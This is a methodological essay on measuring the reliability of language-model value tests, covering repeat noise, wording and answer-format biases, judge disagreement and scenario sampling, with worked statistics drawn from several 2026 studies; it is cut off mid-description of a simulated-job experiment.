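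Most of the changes cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed, 56 in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other, for a net shift of 7. If each change had been equally likely to favour either model, a net shift of about 10 would have been typical. Changes were also more common where the judge's verdict was close. Of the prompts that were exact ties in a separate run, 43 per cent changed, compared with about 5 per cent of those with the clearest verdicts.

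This experiment measured a judge's verdicts about quality, not a model's values, so the 21.2 per cent figure shouldn't be applied to a value test. Yorke chose two closely matched models, which produces many near-ties. The format also mattered: only 2 to 7 per cent of outcomes changed when the judge gave a verdict without reasoning first (and with some other instructions removed). The arithmetic of averaging does carry over, because it works the same way for any set of independent answers.

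Answers to questionnaires and moral questions are similarly unsteady. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models answered three questionnaire items twice with identical prompts, and only 70.5 per cent of the paired answers matched exactly, but an average over 35 repeated items was reproducible. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put moral questions about healthcare to 19 model configurations ten times each. For the median configuration, the most common answer made up 63 to 84 per cent of the repeats, depending on the question. The answers were on five- or seven-point scales, so many of those that differed may have moved by only one point. A forced choice between two actions could be more or less steady.

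How much this matters depends on the claim. A tester needs a steady average to say that A favours security more than B over 200 scenarios, but needs repeats of a single scenario to say that A would oppose the particular quarantine order in it. Even averages can be too noisy when models score close together. In Yorke's three runs, the same model placed 11th, 7th and 11th among 28.

### Repeats that mislead

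Some repeated answers are copies of an earlier one. Providers often store the processed prompt to save time, which is harmless because the model still generates a new answer. But if software stores the answer and returns it the next time it receives the same prompt, the measured noise is zero, however much the model's answers would have varied. Lin reports that OpenAI and Anthropic don't do this themselves, but the tester's own software or an intermediary service might. A long free-text answer that comes back word for word at temperature 1 is a strong sign that it was stored. Lin suggests switching off answer storage or adding a unique identifier to each prompt. Switching it off is better, because an identifier changes the prompt slightly and any effect it has will count as noise.

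Repeats inside one conversation aren't independent. A model that can see its first answer may repeat it to stay consistent, which makes the noise look too small. It may also treat the repeated question as a hint that the first answer was wrong and switch, which makes the noise look too large. Ten answers from one conversation count as a single cluster, so independent repeats require separate conversations.

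A model can answer a repeated prompt consistently even when its choice depends on the wording. Suppose it chooses security with probability 0.99 under one wording of a scenario and 0.02 under another. The within-item variance is at most 0.02 in both cases, so repeats of either wording suggest a firm preference. A model that always picks the first option, or always answers "no", will also give the same answer on every repeat. Lee therefore compared agreement on repeated prompts with agreement across different versions of a scenario, and interpreted high agreement on repeats but low agreement across versions as sensitivity to framing. (Lee's repeats came three to four weeks later, so they also include any change between days.) With few repeats, a model may also look more certain than it is. A model that chooses an option with probability 0.9 will give five identical answers 59 per cent of the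 time.

The last mistake is pseudoreplication, which means counting repeats as if they were new scenarios. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each scenario first, then calculating the standard error from those averages. If a tester asks 40 scenarios 25 times each, and the model's probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this method gives the model's score a standard error of 4.7 points. Treating all 1,000 answers as independent would give 1.6 points.

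## Measuring the effect of wording, answer format and scorer

Repeating an identical prompt measures noise, but an answer may also depend on how the tester phrased the question, laid out the options or scored the reply. To find out how much, the tester puts the same scenario to the model in several versions that differ only in form. (New scenarios are a separate matter, because they change what the question is about.)

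### Crossing the features

Five features of a question are easy to change without changing its content: the wording, the order of the options, their labels (A and B, or 1 and 2), the polarity (whether the question asks if the model approves of an action or opposes it) and the answer format (for example, only the label or the full text of the option). A tester can measure the effect of each feature separately as follows.

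1. Choose at least two settings for each feature.
2. Write a version of the scenario for every combination of settings, which statisticians call a crossed design. Two settings for each of five features give 2⁵ = 32 versions.
3. Have someone who didn't write the versions check that they all ask the same thing.
4. Put every version to every model several times, in a fresh conversation each time.
5. For each feature, average the answers to all versions with one setting and subtract the average for the other setting. Both averages contain the same mix of the other four features, so their separate effects cancel.

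A crossed design uses every answer to estimate the effect of every feature. With five repeats of each version, a scenario has 160 answers, and each feature's effect is a comparison of 80 answers with the other 80. If the within-item variance is 0.16, noise gives that comparison a standard error of 6.3 points. If the tester instead starts from one basic version and changes one feature at a time, the same 160 answers cover six versions, with about 27 answers each, and the standard error rises to 11 points. The tester also can't see whether two features matter only in combination. Some combinations of features make no sense (a rating scale has no option labels), so the tester may need to run a separate crossed design within each format and compare the formats afterwards.

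Order, labels and polarity have few settings, so a tester can use all of them equally often, but a scenario can be worded in endless ways, and any test includes only a sample of them. Suppose a tester writes eight wordings of a scenario, asks each ten times, and finds that the rate of choosing security has a variance of 0.030 across wordings. If a single answer to a given wording has an average variance of 0.16, noise alone would produce 0.16 ÷ 10 = 0.016. The remaining 0.014 comes from wording, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points between wordings. Averaging over all eight reduces the error from wording to about 4 points.

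Form effects distort a comparison of models when they differ in size or direction between the models.

### The flip pair

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) ran a crossed test on ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Varying the reasoning settings gave 23 configurations, which together answered 1.35 million prompts about 20 moral dilemmas. Each dilemma is a choice between doing the most good overall and following a moral rule, on subjects such as sacrificing some people to save others, redistribution and assisted dying. Within each dilemma, only the question after the story varied. Huang's main results use 18 of the dilemmas, excluding two about a vet because some models refused to answer them.

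The answer to a single yes-or-no question is ambiguous. A model that says "yes" when asked whether it approves of a quarantine order may support the order. It may also tend to choose the word "yes", the answer listed first, or any affirmative reply. Huang separates these explanations with flip pairs, which are two versions of a question that pose the same decision but swap which answer supports a given side.

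In this invented example, security means supporting the quarantine order.

| Question | Answers listed as | Answer for security | Model chooses security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you approve of the order? | yes or no | yes, listed first | 45% |
| Do you oppose the order? | yes or no | no, listed second | 95% |
| Do you approve of the order? | no or yes | yes, listed second | 55% |
| Do you oppose the order? | no or yes | no, listed first | 85% |

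Someone who used only the first version would conclude that the model leans slightly towards freedom. With only the second, the model would appear to choose security almost every time. Let p₊ be the probability of choosing security when "yes" is the answer for security, and p₋ the probability when "no" is. Huang's two formulas are

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 (stance)

b = p₊ − p₋ (bias)

For the two versions that list "yes" first, the stance is z = 0.45 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.40 and the bias is b = 0.45 − 0.95 = −0.50. Both measures range from −1 to +1. A stance of 0.40 means choosing security 70 per cent of the time on average, since (1 + 0.40) ÷ 2 = 0.70. A model that always said "no" would have a stance of 0 and a bias of −1.

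The bias of −0.50 still combines the effects of word and position, because "no" is also the second answer in those versions. The other two versions list "no" first, so comparing the two pairs separates the effects. The stance is again 0.40, but the bias is 0.55 − 0.85 = −0.30. The effect of the word is the average of the two biases, −0.40, and the effect of position is half their difference, −0.10, which together give the original −0.50. This model strongly favors the word "no" and weakly favors the second answer.

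It is still unclear whether the model is biased towards the word "no" or towards negative verdicts. To find out, Huang replaced the words with letters, as in "A for yes or B for no", and varied the verb, which letter meant yes, and which letter came first, giving eight versions. If a model still gives more affirmative than negative replies after averaging over letters and positions, it is biased towards the affirmative verdict itself.

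### Different biases in different models

The table shows Huang's results for three models with reasoning switched off. Negative figures mean a bias towards "no" or towards the answer listed last.

| Model | Bias with "yes" listed first | Word | Position | Affirmative verdict, with letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
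| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | about −0.05 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to nearly everything, whether the question was about approving or opposing. When the answers were letters, it had no measurable preference for rejecting things. Luna, a recent OpenAI model, would pass an ordinary check that flips the question and looks for a change. With letters, though, it was 42 points more likely to support a course of action when supporting it was the affirmative answer. The same effect appeared with every other set of labels that Huang fully crossed, ranging from +0.16 to +0.42.

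A test that only asks "Do you approve?", with "yes" listed first, shifts a model's rate by half its bias. Sonnet 4.5 would lose about 45 points and Luna about 4. If the two models had exactly the same stance, they would appear about 41 points apart, and repeating the test would not reveal the error.

Both headline figures need qualifying. The −0.91 is based on 42.6 per cent of the planned sets of matching answers, because Huang's program couldn't read at least one answer in each of the other sets. Luna's +0.42 comes from questions flipped by changing one word, "approve", to "oppose". When Huang instead wrote two full questions, one about each of the two courses, Luna's pull shrank to between +0.07 and +0.13, and the confidence intervals included zero. The +0.42 therefore describes how Luna handles approve-and-oppose pairs, and it is weak evidence of a general tendency to say yes.

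Another objection to the method is that someone who neither approves nor opposes a quarantine order can answer "no" to both questions without any bias. Huang offers three replies. First, the models committed to a course 97.5 per cent of the time in free text, where they were not forced to choose. Second, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini were both close to undecided on nearly all the dilemmas, yet had very different word pulls (−0.70 and −0.03). Third, the pull towards "no" disappeared when letters replaced the words, although a truly neutral model should reject both statements in letters too. The third reply is the most persuasive, but Sonnet 4.5 has complete sets of lettered answers for only 11 of the 18 dilemmas.

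Other models had different mixtures of biases. In the yes-or-no questions, the two Google configurations favoured the answer listed first, while every sizeable position effect in a Claude model favoured the last. The direction could reverse within one model when the answers had other labels. After a correction for multiple comparisons, 20 of the 23 configurations still had at least one bias larger than 0.05. Neither a model's age nor its size predicted which biases it had, so a tester can't apply the same correction to every model's score.

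Reasoning before answering reduced some of the biases. It moved Sonnet 4.5's total bias 0.70 closer to zero. Luna's total bias stayed at about −0.08 however much reasoning Huang requested, but its pull towards the affirmative verdict fell from +0.42 to +0.22. Testers should also record how much reasoning a model actually does, because Sonnet 5 did none on 99 per cent of calls when set to low effort.

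### Close calls show the most bias

A form effect is largest when the model is nearly undecided. Huang describes this with a logistic function σ, which turns any number into a probability:

p₊ = σ((θ + m) ÷ s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m) ÷ s)

θ is the model's stance on the dilemma, m is the strength of the pull, and s sets how gradually the model moves from one side to the other. When m and s are both 0.2 and the model is exactly undecided (θ = 0), the two probabilities are 73 and 27 per cent, and the bias is 0.46. If the model strongly favours one side (θ = 0.8), they are 99 and 95 per cent, and the bias is only 0.04, even though the model is equally susceptible to the pull.

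A small average bias can therefore mean that a model is robust, or only that the test contained few close calls. GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning off had almost no word bias even though 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for it, which is good evidence of robustness. Gemini 3 Flash also had small biases, but only three dilemmas were close for it, and in the fitted model those biases resulted from two large pulls in opposite directions. Value tests are designed to set good things against each other, so they tend to contain close calls, where wording and answer format matter most.

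### Ratings and free text

To measure the stance θ, Huang had the models rate how acceptable each of two courses of action was, instead of asking yes-or-no questions. θ is the rating of one course minus the rating of the other, on a scale from −1 to +1. The 24 versions of the rating question combined two scale lengths, three wordings, two scale directions and the two courses. The standard deviation across versions was 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration, while the yes-or-no biases went up to 0.91.

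The generalizability coefficient (G), which measures how reliably items can be ranked, was between 0.79 and 0.97 for a single version chosen at random. The items here are the dilemmas within one configuration, so these values show that a model ranks the dilemmas by acceptability in a similar order whichever version it sees. They don't show that the ratings would rank different models reliably, and Huang warns that the scale may not have the same units in different models.

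Differences between repeated answers contributed little to the spread. In the median configuration, leftover noise accounted for 9.8 per cent of the variance between versions, and the form of the question accounted for the rest. Wording was the largest part of the form variance, at 44.6 per cent, followed by combinations of wording and scale direction (25.3 per cent) and direction alone (19.9 per cent). Scale length hardly mattered. A tester who can afford 24 answers per scenario would do far better to ask 24 versions once each than to ask one version 24 times.

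In the third format, free text, the models stated in their own words what they would do, and a separate model recorded which course each had chosen. Over the dilemmas, the stances recorded from free text had a median correlation of 0.87 with the ratings and 0.87 with the balanced yes-or-no answers. Three formats that agree this well within a model are together a better basis for a score than any one alone. Chetvergov and colleagues found much weaker agreement between choices and free text, but they compared rankings of ten values. Their scorers also had to decide which values a text expressed, which is harder than recording which of two courses a model chose.

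### When a model can calculate the answer

Mikaelson and colleagues at Rethink Priorities tried many more rewordings of a single question, which asks the model to choose between a sure number of tokens and a gamble. They wrote 37 structural variants, which restate the gamble ("5 in 10 times" for "50%"), and 31 semantic variants, which add a sentence that shouldn't matter, such as a remark that a financial adviser will review the answer. They then estimated the model's indifference point for each variant.

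With the most extreme fifth of the variants excluded, Claude Opus 5's estimates spanned 0.86 tokens across the structural variants and 0.91 across the semantic ones. None of these ranges exceeded 0.004 tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.6.

Even so, Opus 5 may be less sensitive to wording than its ranges suggest, because a range includes noise and grows with the number of versions. If each variant's estimate is as noisy as repeats of one prompt were (a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens), the middle 80 per cent of a large set would cover about 0.80 tokens even if wording had no effect (2.56 standard deviations, for a normal distribution). On the same assumption, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of 0.44 tokens. The 0.95-token effect of option order is a little over twice that standard error, and the 1.46-token effect of showing all the amounts together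 is over three times it. Reporting a variance component for each feature, with noise subtracted, would have made the comparison easier.

Mikaelson and colleagues base their expected-value explanation partly on fifteen OpenAI models of different ages and sizes. The gamble's expected value is 10 tokens. Among the full-size models, the indifference point rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which they count as neutral towards risk. The answers also depended less on form with each generation. Older models came closer to neutrality when they could reason first or see all the amounts at once, both of which make the calculation easier.

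Some of their other scenarios don't fit this explanation. When the prompt stated that a low result would trigger a definite consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, the models avoided the risk instead of maximising expected value, but rewording shifted their answers by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a normalised scale. When a low result only meant less of something, such as revenue, rewording shifted their answers by 0.15 to 0.24. The researchers now suspect that answers are steady whenever the model can settle on one rule, whatever the rule is. This is still a hypothesis, because they had only three purpose-built cases of each kind.

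If this is right, how consistently a model answers a value test depends partly on how the tester writes the scenarios. A scenario in which a hospital will certainly collapse without a quarantine order may get the same answer in every version because it leaves little to weigh. A scenario with an open conflict between security and freedom is more likely to get answers that change between versions.

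### The earlier evidence from surveys

Much of the doubt about value surveys comes from tests of older models. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They asked whether researchers could treat a model's apparent agreement with a national culture as a property of the model, and tested three assumptions.

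Two experiments tested whether models' answers stay stable when the prompt changes. In the first, models answered 180 questions from international opinion surveys, with the answer scale running up or down and replies given as a number or in words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries' human answers. In the second, models compared job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values. Asking for reasons first had an effect of 0.77 on one cultural dimension and 0.015 on another. Changing the model's role from hiring manager to applicant or career coach also shifted the ratings. The survey experiment isolates the effect of format better, since a hiring manager and an applicant might reasonably want different things from a letter.

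The second assumption was extrapolability, the idea that a model's agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts its agreement on others. Khan and colleagues had models answer a 24-question survey as people from 65 countries would. They then grouped the countries by all six cultural dimensions in the survey and checked whether a few dimensions gave the same groups. With one or two dimensions, the match was close to chance. Human survey data had the same problem, so it isn't unique to language models, but it does mean that a model's score for security against freedom is of little use for predicting its other values.

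The third was steerability, or whether a prompt can make a model answer like people from a given country. With a simple instruction, the distance between the models' answers and human answers was 6.14 times the distance between people of different countries. An automatically optimised prompt reduced this ratio to 1.94. A persona therefore changes a model's answers without reliably matching them to those of the people it is meant to represent. This makes it another feature of a value test to vary or leave out.

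Their last experiment tested the effect of a neutral option. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o about every pair of 11 countries in both orders. With a four-point scale that forced a preference, it again favoured some countries. With a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" every time. The forced answers could still reflect a slight preference that GPT-4o doesn't state when it can answer "no preference". But they can't show how strong that preference is, and a test without a neutral option will turn even a very weak one into a ranking.

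In the gamble results, OpenAI's models became clearly more stable across generations on a question with a calculable answer. Huang's results do not show similar stability on moral questions, even though the panel includes newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna.

### The scorer as a facet

Free text removes the answer code but brings in a scorer, and the scorer has tendencies of its own. To separate them from the model's, the tester has several scorers read the same answers. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, did this with five models that acted both as contestants and as judges. One of their two tests was MT-Bench, which has 80 questions and marks from 1 to 10. For one model, they write each mark as

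mark = panel average + scenario effect + repeat effect + judge offset + residual

The judge offset is how far one judge's average mark for that model lies from the average of all five. With n scenarios, r answers to each and K of the five judges, the variance of the model's overall score is

scenario ÷ n + repeat ÷ (n × r) + residual ÷ (n × r × K) + (judge ÷ K) × (5 − K) ÷ 4

where each word stands for that source's variance. For GPT-5.2 these were 0.634 for scenarios, 0.076 for repeats, 0.564 for the residual and 0.339 for judges. With 80 scenarios, one answer to each and one judge, the first three contribute 0.016 in total. The judge contributes the full 0.339, which is 95 per cent of the variance, and more scenarios can't reduce it. With all five judges the last term is zero, because the panel's average is by definition the target.

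That 95 per cent applies to the level of one model's score. If a judge is equally generous to every model, the generosity cancels when the models are compared. The marks for the top two models show how much of the judge's effect remains in a comparison.

| Judge | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 7.91 | +0.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.98 | 8.81 | +0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.20 | 8.67 | −0.47 |
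| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.88 | 9.71 | +0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.68 | 8.49 | +0.19 |

Gemini's score varies by 1.86 points from judge to judge, but the gap between Gemini and GPT-5.2 varies by only 0.66. Most of the variation in the gap comes from GPT-5.2, the only judge that ranks itself above Gemini. This judge-by-model interaction can reverse a comparison, which is a good reason not to use a model, or one closely related to it, as the only scorer of its own answers.

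Having every judge mark every answer takes many judge calls. Zhu and colleagues instead shuffle the scenarios and assign the judges in rotation, so that with 80 scenarios and one answer to each, each of the five judges marks 16. The judges' offsets cancel, and the test needs no more calls than it would with a single judge. They then compared methods using five judge calls per scenario and counted how often the top model differed from the full panel's choice. It differed in 51 per cent of simulated tests with one judge, 27 per cent when all five judges marked the same answer, and 20 per cent with rotation, which uses the five calls on five separate answers. Some reversals were unavoidable because the panel's averages for the top three models lay within 0.14 points of one another. Rotation doesn't remove a judge's reaction to particular scenarios, which stays in the residual, or a bias that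 all five judges share, which becomes part of the target.

How much scorers disagree depends on what they have to score. *Same Text, Different Numbers* covers thirteen measures of 1,946 company earnings calls. Besides the 34.4 per cent of the variance that came from the texts, on average 33.4 per cent came from some scorers giving higher marks than others and 32.2 per cent from scorers reacting differently to particular texts. With k scorers, the reliability for ranking texts is

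G = text ÷ (text + scorer-by-text ÷ k)

The dependability index (Φ), which is reliability for reading a score as an absolute level, also counts the differences in generosity as error:

Φ = text ÷ (text + scorer ÷ k + scorer-by-text ÷ k)

With the average shares of variance and one scorer, G is 0.52 and Φ is 0.34. With seven scorers, G averaged 0.84 and Φ averaged 0.72 across the thirteen measures. Sentiment had the highest values, 0.97 and 0.95. Integrity, which is closer to what a value test measures, had a G of 0.76 and a Φ of only 0.51. A tester needs more scorers to say that a model expresses a high level of a value than to rank answers.

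Clearer instructions may not make scorers agree. The scorers agreed least on the measure with the most explicit rule. It told them to count specific items, such as names and dates, and divide by the number of words. Their word counts differed widely, and substituting the true count raised the average correlation between scorers from 0.23 to 0.47. In another case, two models pointed to the same remarks about tariffs but disagreed about what counts as political risk, so one gave the call a risk score of 0.75 and the other gave it 0. Scorers could likewise disagree about whether a reply that recommends a seat belt expresses the value "security".

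Scorers agree much more often when their task is narrower. Huang's scorers only had to record which of two actions the model chose, and scorers from two model families agreed on 99.3 per cent of the replies. All 159 disagreements were about whether the model had made a choice at all. When both scorers found a clear choice, as they did in more than 22,000 cases, they always recorded the same one. When a scenario forces a choice between security and freedom, it is therefore safer to ask the scorer which action the model recommends than how much security the text expresses.

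Simple rules can also introduce errors. Huang's program for reading yes-or-no replies failed on 2,400 of 6,912 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. All but one were clear answers that the model had put in bold with a full stop inside. The program failed more often on dilemmas where the model had a weaker stance, so dropping the answers it couldn't read would have removed many of the close calls, where form effects are largest. Huang repeated the analysis with a more tolerant program and found effects in the same directions.

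Adding scorers shows where they disagree, but detecting an error they share requires answers whose correct scores are already known. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten points, using answers constructed so that the correct verdicts were known. A common reliability coefficient was almost the same for Haiku's verdicts (0.522) as for the correct ones (0.523), so it didn't reveal Haiku's mistakes. Comparing the two sets of verdicts directly showed that Haiku credited 10.4 per cent of the missing points and overlooked 0.1 per cent of those present. A value scorer with the same leniency would credit replies with expressing a value such as security when they don't, and would inflate scores more for models that rarely express it than for models that often do. The study also recommends rephrasing the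 scorer's instructions, since repeating the same instructions measures only the scorer's noise.

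## Measuring the effect of the scenarios chosen

Unlike a new wording, a new scenario changes what the models have to decide, and they may not all react the same way. The table gives invented rates at which two models choose security, assuming the tester repeated every prompt often enough to make noise negligible.

| Scenario | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport searches | 85% | 90% | −5 |
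| Quarantine order | 90% | 50% | +40 |
| Phone surveillance | 40% | 50% | −10 |
| Ban on a protest | 25% | 30% | −5 |
| Mean of all four | 60% | 55% | +5 |
| Mean without the quarantine order | 50% | 56.7% | −6.7 |

Model A scores as more security-minded than model B overall, yet B chooses security more often in three of the four scenarios. If the tester drops the quarantine order, B scores higher. The ranking reverses because of a model-by-scenario interaction, in which the quarantine scenario makes A, but not B, more likely to choose security.

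A scenario effect can't do this, because it changes both rates by the same amount and leaves the gap between them unchanged. If the tester replaced the protest ban with a scenario where both rates were 60 points higher, the two means would rise by 15 points, to 75 and 70 per cent, and A would still lead by 5 points.

The four gaps in the last column also show how uncertain the lead is. Their standard deviation is 23.5 points, so their mean has a standard error of 23.5 ÷ √4 = 11.7 points, more than twice the lead. If gaps in other scenarios vary as much, the tester would need about 140 scenarios to reduce the standard error to 2 points.

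In Lee's results, all eight models chose Security more often when the decision was immediate than when it was long-term, which is a scenario effect. The difference ranged from 2.6 to 21.4 points across models, which is an interaction. The subject of the scenario also affected the rankings. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 had the sixth-highest win rate for Security overall and the third-highest in defence, while GPT-5 Nano came first and Claude Haiku 4.5 last in both. In this case the interaction changed the order of models with similar scores but not of those with scores far apart.

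When there are only a few scenarios, removing one can drastically change how models rank. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, scored nine models from 0 to 1 on how coherently they behaved in three scenarios. Kimi K2.6 had the highest average, at 0.75. Without the scenario about a financial company's data policy, it would have come seventh, and Mistral Large would have risen from fifth to second. These scores measure consistency rather than a value, and Libert and colleagues warn against reading them as a ranking of models, but an average of value scores over three scenarios would be just as sensitive to the choice of scenarios.

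### Drawing scenarios from a defined range

A tester who writes whatever scenarios come to mind can't say which larger set they represent. A more defensible procedure starts from the claim.

1. Write down the range, for example "public measures that protect people by restricting a freedom".
2. Divide it into cells by features that might affect the answer, such as the subject and the severity of the threat.
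3. Give each cell a share. Equal shares may suit a general claim about security and freedom, while a hospital choosing a model would give most of the weight to medicine.
4. Write more scenarios for each cell than the test needs, discard faulty ones by rules fixed before any model has answered, and draw at random from the rest.

Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) followed most of these steps in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They crossed 50 combinations of moral concerns (such as care, or loyalty together with fairness) with four social settings, from personal relationships to the treatment of outsiders. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote 4,532 short cases for the 200 cells. Automatic checks rejected 318, and the researchers kept 1,000, or about five per cell.

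They chose those five by preferring, within each cell, the cases whose vocabulary most clearly expressed the intended concern, so their set represents clear cases better than ambiguous ones. The same rule could leave many of the close calls out of a test of security against freedom. GPT-5.4 was also one of the eight models they tested, as was Claude Opus 4.6, which supplied the themes. Having people or several outside models write the scenarios would be safer, since a single writer may give them all the same slant.

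A test can cover many value conflicts but include few scenarios for each. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) uses 36 scenarios, three for each of twelve pairs of opposed values, so any statement about Security against Self-Direction depends on three scenarios. Lee's design has 315 dilemmas for that pair.

The scenarios should also be new. In a side experiment, Libert and colleagues used a published scenario that tempts a model to trade on inside information. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never traded on it in 27,000 trials with altered wording and names. The results can't show whether these models firmly oppose insider trading or learned in training to refuse in that particular scenario.

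### Testing on a held-out half

Before running anything, the tester can randomly split the scenarios in each cell into two halves and set one aside. The tester uses the other half to try out prompts, remove broken items and look for patterns. If that half suggests that model A chooses security more often than model B, the tester writes down that prediction and runs the held-out half once. This guards against the common error of trying many subsets and scoring rules and reporting the one that separates the models best, which favors differences that arose by chance.

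With many models, the two halves also give a measure of reliability. The tester scores every model on each half and correlates the two sets of scores. Half a test is less reliable than a whole one, so the Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability r of the full test from the correlation h between the halves:

r = 2h ÷ (1 + h)

A correlation of 0.60 between halves becomes 0.75 for the full test.

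Splitting repeats of the same questions into halves checks for noise, but not for the effect of which questions were chosen. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies the same formula to halves made this way. The study measured how much irrelevant text changed eight models' accuracy on each question of several knowledge tests. On one test, the changes per question were fairly consistent between the two halves of a model's repeats, with an average correlation of 0.73 (about 0.84 after the correction). Between models, the correlation was close to zero, which is too low for noise to explain. Each model was vulnerable on different questions, with almost no pattern shared across models, which is a model-by-scenario interaction.

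A held-out half of the scenarios can't reveal a slant in the whole collection. The two deterministic models described earlier differed by 15 points because a 40-scenario test had twelve medical scenarios and only six on surveillance. Splitting each subject evenly puts six medical and three surveillance scenarios in each half, so the 15-point gap appears in both. The tester would then take the gap as confirmed, even though it comes from the mix of scenarios.

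Tests of persuasion show the same weakness. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compared nine methods, eight of which had split-half reliabilities between 0.82 and 0.99. The method with a reliability of 0.82 was about eating less meat, and its rankings of the fifteen models differed considerably between its two personas (correlation −0.30). A stricter check for a value test would hold out whole subjects, or use scenarios that a different person wrote from the same description of the range.

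### Agreement between variants and on retests

To diagnose why models contradict themselves, Lee had each model make up five dilemmas, called variants, for each combination of value pair and conditions, and choose a side in each dilemma at temperature 0. All five choices matched in 57.4 to 69.2 per cent of combinations, depending on the model. When Lee repeated some of the prompts, the models made the same choice in 91.7 to 98.6 per cent of cases. Lee used these two measures to define four diagnoses.

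| | Variants mostly agree | Variants often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Retests mostly agree | Stable hierarchy of values | Sensitivity to framing |
| Retests often disagree | Random instability | Incoherence |

Lee places all eight models in the top right cell and concludes that most of the instability comes from how the dilemma is told, and only a little from chance.

The two percentages are not directly comparable, because five answers have more chances to disagree than two. The share of matching pairs puts them on one scale. Five answers form ten pairs, of which all ten match when the answers agree, six match in a four-to-one split, and four match in a three-to-two split. If F is the share of combinations with full agreement, the share of matching pairs is therefore between F + 0.4(1 − F) and F + 0.6(1 − F).

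| | All five agree | Any two agree |
|---|---|---|
| Variants, least consistent model | 57.4% | 74.4 to 83.0% |
| Variants, most consistent model | 69.2% | 81.5 to 87.7% |
| Retests, lowest model | – | 91.7% |
| Retests, highest model | – | 98.6% |

A difference of roughly 30 points shrinks to between 9 and 17 when we compare the lowest figures with each other and the highest with each other. Even on the most favourable reading, the most consistent model scores 87.7 per cent, 4 points below the lowest retest figure. So the models do change their choices more between variants than between repeats of a prompt, but the difference is much smaller than in the headline figures.

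When a question has two options, at least three of any five answers must agree. Lee found this level of agreement among the five variants in every combination and for every model, and takes it as confirmation that the models have genuine preferences, but coin tosses would give the same result. All five tosses would match only 6 per cent of the time, so the figures for full agreement are much better evidence that the models aren't choosing at random.

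Lee found that the variants disagreed most when a model had to choose between neighbouring values in Schwartz's scheme, such as Security and Universalism (concern for all people and for nature), and least when the values were distant, such as Hedonism and Universalism. Lee attributes this to the distance between the motives. A simpler explanation is that Security and Universalism were among the top three values of every model, so the choice between them was close, whereas Hedonism was near the bottom for most models. As with wording, small differences change close choices most easily.

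The label "sensitivity to framing" is also doubtful, because the models wrote the stories themselves. A prompt about security and freedom in healthcare could lead to a story about compulsory vaccination in one variant and a locked psychiatric ward in the next. A model that chooses differently in the two stories has responded to different content, perhaps sensibly. A model that keeps writing nearly the same story will look more consistent than one that writes more varied stories. Since no two models faced the same items, their agreement figures can't show which is steadier. Lee acknowledges the lack of common stimuli and recommends adding a set of ready-made scenarios that are the same for every model.

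Lee writes that the retests came three to four weeks after the first run and that all the results date from 16 March to 10 April 2026. Both statements can't be true for Google's Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5, which Lee lists as accessed on 9 and 10 April. If their retests came much sooner, the high agreement is evidence of consistency over a shorter period than Lee reports. Lee also measured consistency in only four of the seven domains.

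Outsiders can't settle these points because the AI Integrity Organization, which runs the benchmark, does not publish the scenario texts or scoring algorithms. Lee is the organization's founder and chief executive. The figures may still be right, but a team with no stake in the benchmark should repeat the comparison on open scenarios before anyone relies on it.

### Artifact or proper sensitivity to context

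A person can consistently support quarantine for a deadly disease and oppose it for a mild one. A value test should therefore distinguish changes in answers that have a reason from those that don't. Here, two invented models decide on a quarantine order at three levels of danger, each described in two wordings that give the same facts.

| Deaths among the infected | Model C, wording 1 | Model C, wording 2 | Model D, wording 1 | Model D, wording 2 |
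|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 25% | 15% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 55% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 95% | 20% | 95% |

Both models choose security 56 per cent of the time overall, but Model C's choices depend mainly on the danger, while Model D's depend mainly on the wording. A test that varied only the danger would make D appear to have a steady preference, strong or weak depending on the wording the tester happened to use.

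Libert and colleagues applied this principle in an experiment that placed nine models in simulated jobs, where each had to decide whether to take one action. In one job, the model monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak. An engineer wants it to intervene at once, but it has been instructed to wait for a legal review. In another, it advises a confused elderly customer who might be sold an upgrade. In the third, a prospective customer of a financial service asks what happens to personal data, and the model can answer or link to the privacy policy, which it has been instructed to prefer.

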